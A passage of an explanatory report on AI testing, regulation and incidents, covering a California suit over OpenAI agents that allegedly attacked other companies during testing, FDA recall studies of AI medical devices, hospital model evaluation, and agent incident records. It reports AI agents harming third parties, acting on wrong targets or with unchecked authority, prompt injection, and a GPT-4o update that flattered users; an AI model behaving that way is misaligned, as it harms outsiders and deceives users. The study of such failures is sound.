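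The court has yet to decide whether these allegations are true. One of the main disputes is likely to be over what OpenAI could have predicted. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI says other laboratories have the same problem, which supports its complaint of unfair treatment but may also help Bonta argue that a careful developer would have expected something like this.

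The claims Xinhua describes rest on a general law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, although a court could count violations differently. Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, and OpenAI has more to lose from these requests than from the penalties.

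The case also shows a gap in laws that focus on release. The agents did the damage during a test, and the AI Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer could therefore comply and still neglect smaller attacks on other companies.

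### Whether documentation duties improve testing

Most of these regimes require or recommend documents more than particular test results. Documentation can improve testing by exposing gaps. Outside reviewers could identify what was missing from DeepMind's safety case because the company had published it. A legal duty to list hazards might have prompted OpenAI to test its GPT-4o update for sycophancy.

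Paperwork can also replace testing, which is the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues warn about. A company under pressure may write whatever the inspector expects and leave the tests unchanged. This hurts small companies more than large ones, because the same people often have to write the documents and run the tests.

The usefulness of a requirement depends largely on whether a company can fail it. If a regulator asked the hospital tool's makers to "describe how you tested the system", they could comply with a page about the held-out records. If the regulator instead asked them to state, before testing, the lowest acceptable detection rate at each new hospital, and then to submit every result, the document might be shorter, but it would show that the tool failed at Hospital 3.

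By that standard, each regime has a different weakness. The FDA can refuse to clear a device, but it often accepts evidence that leaves out how staff will behave. Article 9 covers foreseeable misuse and residual risk, but many companies will judge their own compliance. SR 26-2 explains how to criticize a model well better than either of the others, but a bank may ignore it without penalty.

Article 9's requirements do not yet apply, so there is no direct evidence on whether they will reduce failures. Because older systems are exempt, systems released before and after the deadlines will be on sale at the same time, and researchers may eventually be able to compare how well the two groups perform at hospitals that took no part in development. The comparison would need care, because companies with weak evidence have the most reason to release before the deadlines.

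## Whether testing before release prevents failures

Testing can find flaws before release. The silent trial of the infant kidney model showed, before any doctor relied on the model, that it was no better than guessing. It is harder to establish whether better-tested systems fail less often in use, because researchers need records of many systems, some well tested and some not. For medical devices in the United States, the FDA publishes summaries of manufacturers' testing and lists of recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects a device or takes it off the market. Two research teams have looked for a link between testing and recalls.

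### Two studies of recalled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a clear association between recalls and a lack of reported clinical validation (testing on patients or their records). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker and less certain association.

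| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Comparison | No reported validation against some | No information about a clinical study against a reported study |
| Result | Odds ratio 2.8 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52) |
| Adjusted for | Type of company, year of clearance, medical specialty | Hardware, medical specialty, problems reported after release and other characteristics |

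The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. In Ren's data, manufacturers recalled 17 of the 218 devices that had no clinical study, so the odds of recall were 17 to 201. They recalled 13 of the 505 devices with a reported study, so the odds were 13 to 492.

odds ratio = (17/201) ÷ (13/492) ≈ 3.2

The chances themselves, 7.8% and 2.6%, differ by a factor of 3.0. This is close to the ratio of the odds because recalls are rare. For common events, the two ratios can differ widely. If the odds of a 50% event rise by a factor of 5.9, its chance rises to 86%, which is only 1.7 times as high.

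A hazard ratio compares recall rates among devices still on the market, which accounts for some devices having had more time to be recalled than others. A ratio of 1.39 means a 39% higher recall rate. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, Ren and colleagues estimate a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if the manufacturer reported a clinical study and 5.4% if the information is missing.

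The interval around the ratio of 1.39 extends from a rate 16% lower to one 3.5 times as high, so the data are compatible with no effect. Ren and colleagues still count missing information as a risk factor because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. Under that threshold, there could be up to a one-in-five chance that the association is absent or in the opposite direction.

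### Why the results differ

The unadjusted odds ratios in the two studies are similar, at 3.2 in Ren and 2.8 in Lee. Most of the difference between their adjusted results therefore probably comes from what each team adjusted for.

Hardware is the most important possible explanation for the higher recall rate that Lee and colleagues found among devices without a reported study. In Ren's study, manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this. Suppose that half of their 398 devices without a reported study contained hardware, compared with 8% of the 505 devices with one, which is consistent with the published totals. If testing made no difference, then at Ren's rates manufacturers would have recalled 7.1% of the devices without a study and 2.9% of those with one. The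 actual rates were 7.5% and 2.6%. The real split may be less extreme, but hardware could explain much of Lee's result.

Ren may have adjusted for too much. The adjustments included problems that users and manufacturers reported after release, such as wrong outputs. Comparing devices with the same complaints hides part of the effect of testing if poor testing lets through flaws that cause complaints and then recalls. Ren's statistical method also pulls weak associations towards "no effect", which is sensible with more than 30 characteristics and only 43 recalls. The true association could therefore be between 1.39 and 2.8.

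Lee and colleagues also report that 43% of recall events came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared in the same way. New devices inflate this figure, because they have not been on sale long enough for a late recall. A fairer measure is the share of devices recalled in each period, which was 3.4% in the first year, then about 1.6% a year for the next two years and 0.9% a year for the following two. Recalls are still concentrated early, as one would expect if ordinary use quickly exposes flaws that testing missed.

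### Why neither study shows cause

Tinglong Dai, one of Lee's co-authors, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the lack of clinical trials is "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". That is plausible, but there are several other explanations for the association.

Both teams relied on public summaries, so they may have missed studies that manufacturers ran but did not report. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92% of recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. But large companies may also sell more devices, so more people could notice a fault. Neither study adjusted for how widely hospitals used each device.

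Many recalls also have nothing to do with AI. Of the 182 recall events in Lee's study, 27 concerned physical or biochemical hazards. Another 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors, which a faulty sensor can cause as easily as a faulty model. A recall happens only if someone notices a problem and the manufacturer acts on it, so a careful manufacturer could recall more devices than a careless one. Lee's count also leaves out flaws that manufacturers fixed with an ordinary software update.

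*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) compiled the data on 903 devices that Ren's team later used. Of the 505 devices with a reported clinical study, 193 had only a retrospective study, which uses past records, and 53 had a prospective one, which follows new patients. The summaries for the other 259 did not specify the design. Manufacturers recalled one of the 193 devices (0.5%) and four of the 53 (7.5%). Prospective studies are more rigorous and surely do not cause recalls. A likelier explanation is that riskier devices need stronger evidence, although five recalls are too few to be sure. Differences in risk between devices could also distort the main comparison.

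*PROACTIVE-AI*, a 2026 tool for predicting recalls, gives the most weight to the number of patients in a device's clinical trials. It uses Lee's dataset, so it is not independent confirmation. A stronger study would compare software with the same purpose and similar sales and measure failures through independent checks instead of recalls.

### How often anyone tests

The hospital tool's makers tested it at each new hospital, but many hospitals do not check the models they use. Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals in *Health Affairs*. According to the University of Minnesota, about 65% used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% had evaluated them for bias (worse results for some groups of patients).

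*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a later government analysis by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), reports that 71% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% did so for bias, up from 63% and 44% in 2023. Including hospitals that evaluated only a few of their models raises the 2024 figures to 82% and 74%. Nong's figures are close to the 2023 shares, so they probably also leave out hospitals that evaluated only a few models.

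The survey answers usually come from a hospital's chief information officer, and only about half of hospitals responded in 2024. Another 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had checked its models for accuracy. A hospital that compared one month of alerts with outcomes could give the same answer as one that ran a year-long trial.

MedTech Dive reported that about 79% of hospitals with predictive models used some from their record-system supplier, and that hospitals that built their own were more likely to test. Wealthier hospitals and those in larger groups also tested more, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. A small rural hospital may therefore be less likely to test a model, even if its patients differ most from those the model was trained on.

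Developers outside medicine seem to have similar habits. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on existing AI models and surveyed 86. Most were well aware of possible failures, but their early checks were often inadequate, particularly when they chose a model. The documentation is often poor too. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, examined 461,181 model descriptions on Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. That left 2% of all the descriptions with anything substantial about risk. Many of these models may be hobby projects, and a developer can test a model without describing the results.

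*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) reviewed models that researchers built in a hurry during the pandemic to diagnose the disease or predict its course. By April 2020 the review had found 66 models and recommended none of them. The final version, from 2022, assessed 606 models or tests of models that predicted the course of the disease. It rated 545 (90%) at high risk of bias, meaning that weaknesses in the study probably made the model look better than it was. The most common problems were too few patients and poor evaluation. Even in the most reliable studies, scores on a measure similar to AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 when researchers developed a model, but from 0.56 to 0.78 when they tested one on outside data.

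### What incident records can show

Recent studies that trace failures back to their causes suggest that many of those causes lie outside the model. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. They attributed 779 (59%) to how people or organisations deployed and managed the system, 297 to misuse and 196 (15%) to the model's own behaviour. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) examines 150 incidents in systems with several connected components. The text-generating model was the point of failure in 31, and the rest arose in parts such as document search, outside tools and the connections between components.

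*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) covers 199 incidents with AI agents. The largest group, 82 incidents, involved instructions from an untrusted source, the weakness that attackers exploit when they hide commands in text an agent reads. But only two of the 72 incidents in real use were attacks of this kind, and 62 involved no attacker. The most common causes in real use were agents acting on the wrong target (23) and agents having authority that nothing checked (21). A company that planned its tests from the full list might spend most of its time on attacks and too little on ordinary mistakes.

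These counts depend on which incidents people record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases draw on news reports and voluntary submissions, so they over-represent sudden and shocking events. The 150 incidents above all had a documented cause and either affected users visibly or triggered an alert to engineers, which excludes slow harm that nobody noticed. Such records also cannot show how often systems fail, because the number of systems in use is unknown, as *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) explains.

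Findings about causes also depend on how researchers choose a cause. Jiao and colleagues assigned one main cause to each incident. In one incident, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers classed this as a failure of the model's reliability, but noted that no person had to confirm the alarm before police responded. Another team could reasonably have chosen the lack of human confirmation as the main cause. Two people coding the same incidents reached an agreement score of 0.67, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers call their findings about causes provisional.

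Hindsight makes the problem worse. Once people know that a patient died after a blood result went missing, the rule that treats missing results as normal looks like an obvious mistake. Before the death, it was one of perhaps a hundred entries in the assumption register, most of which never led to harm. Investigators also study failures without a comparison group. Finding that 80% of failed projects had skipped a silent trial would mean little if 80% of successful projects had skipped one too.

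Dated records can reduce this distortion. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping documents such as assumption registers so that investigators can see what an organisation knew and decided. The company could go further by giving reviewers the pre-release register, without telling them what went wrong, and asking which entries they would have tested. If they do not choose the entry on missing blood results, the failure was harder to foresee than it now appears.

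### The case for releasing early

Some developers argue that they should release a system once it seems reasonably safe and learn the rest from use. Good evidence supports part of this argument. Sidhu and colleagues note that real use can produce failures that earlier assessments did not anticipate, which fits the finding that device recalls are concentrated early. Some pre-release tests, such as deployment simulation, also depend on earlier use because they replay real conversations.

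Delaying release can also harm people if the system works. The Thai eye-screening system eventually detected more sight-threatening cases than the specialists did, so patients whose clinics waited for it may have lost some of their sight. However, although doctors needed help urgently in April 2020, releasing the COVID-19 models sooner would have given them predictions they had no good reason to trust.

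### Harms that are irreversible or hard to see

Learning from use works only if people notice the harm and can correct it. OpenAI noticed that its GPT-4o update flattered users and withdrew it within days. By contrast, hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis model before independent researchers discovered how poorly it performed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, explains that doctors see alerts for one patient at a time and cannot judge a model's performance across a population.

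Automated monitoring helps but misses some problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. User feedback can also miss harm, because the people harmed may not be users. At a school in Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls in the images had never used the app, so its developer could not have learned of the harm from their customer ratings or complaints.

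Corrections can also be slow. In Ren's study, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. Lee and colleagues found that 59% of recall events were still unresolved when their study ended. No later correction helps someone who has died. Jiao and colleagues describe a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot. They point out that harm can build up over such a relationship even if no single reply breaks a safety rule, so a developer who watches only for bad replies may see no warning.

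### When waiting is worth it

For the hospital tool, the choice depends on the speed of detection. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 monthly patients deteriorate, and routine checks alone miss 15 of them. With a working tool, at most eight would go unnoticed, so each month of delay would leave at least seven more patients without the help they needed. But if the tool catches only 60% of deteriorating patients, and nurses rely on it completely and still fail to act on 10% of alerts, 23 patients would go unnoticed, eight more than without the tool.

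Let *p* be the chance that the tool is flawed in this way, *T* the length of a trial in months, and *D* the number of months it would take to discover the flaw in ordinary use and switch the tool off. If the trial would reliably reveal the flaw, waiting is better when

8*pD* > 7(1 − *p*)*T*

If the flaw would go undiscovered for 15 months, which is how long the typical device recall took, the company should wait for a three-month trial if *p* is above about 15%. If the hospital would discover the flaw within a month, the company should wait only if *p* is above about 72%.

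The hospital can shorten *D* by reviewing every patient who deteriorated unnoticed. If this revealed the flaw within two months, the threshold would be about 57%. But by then the flaw would have caused 16 more patients to deteriorate unnoticed, and the review would not help them.
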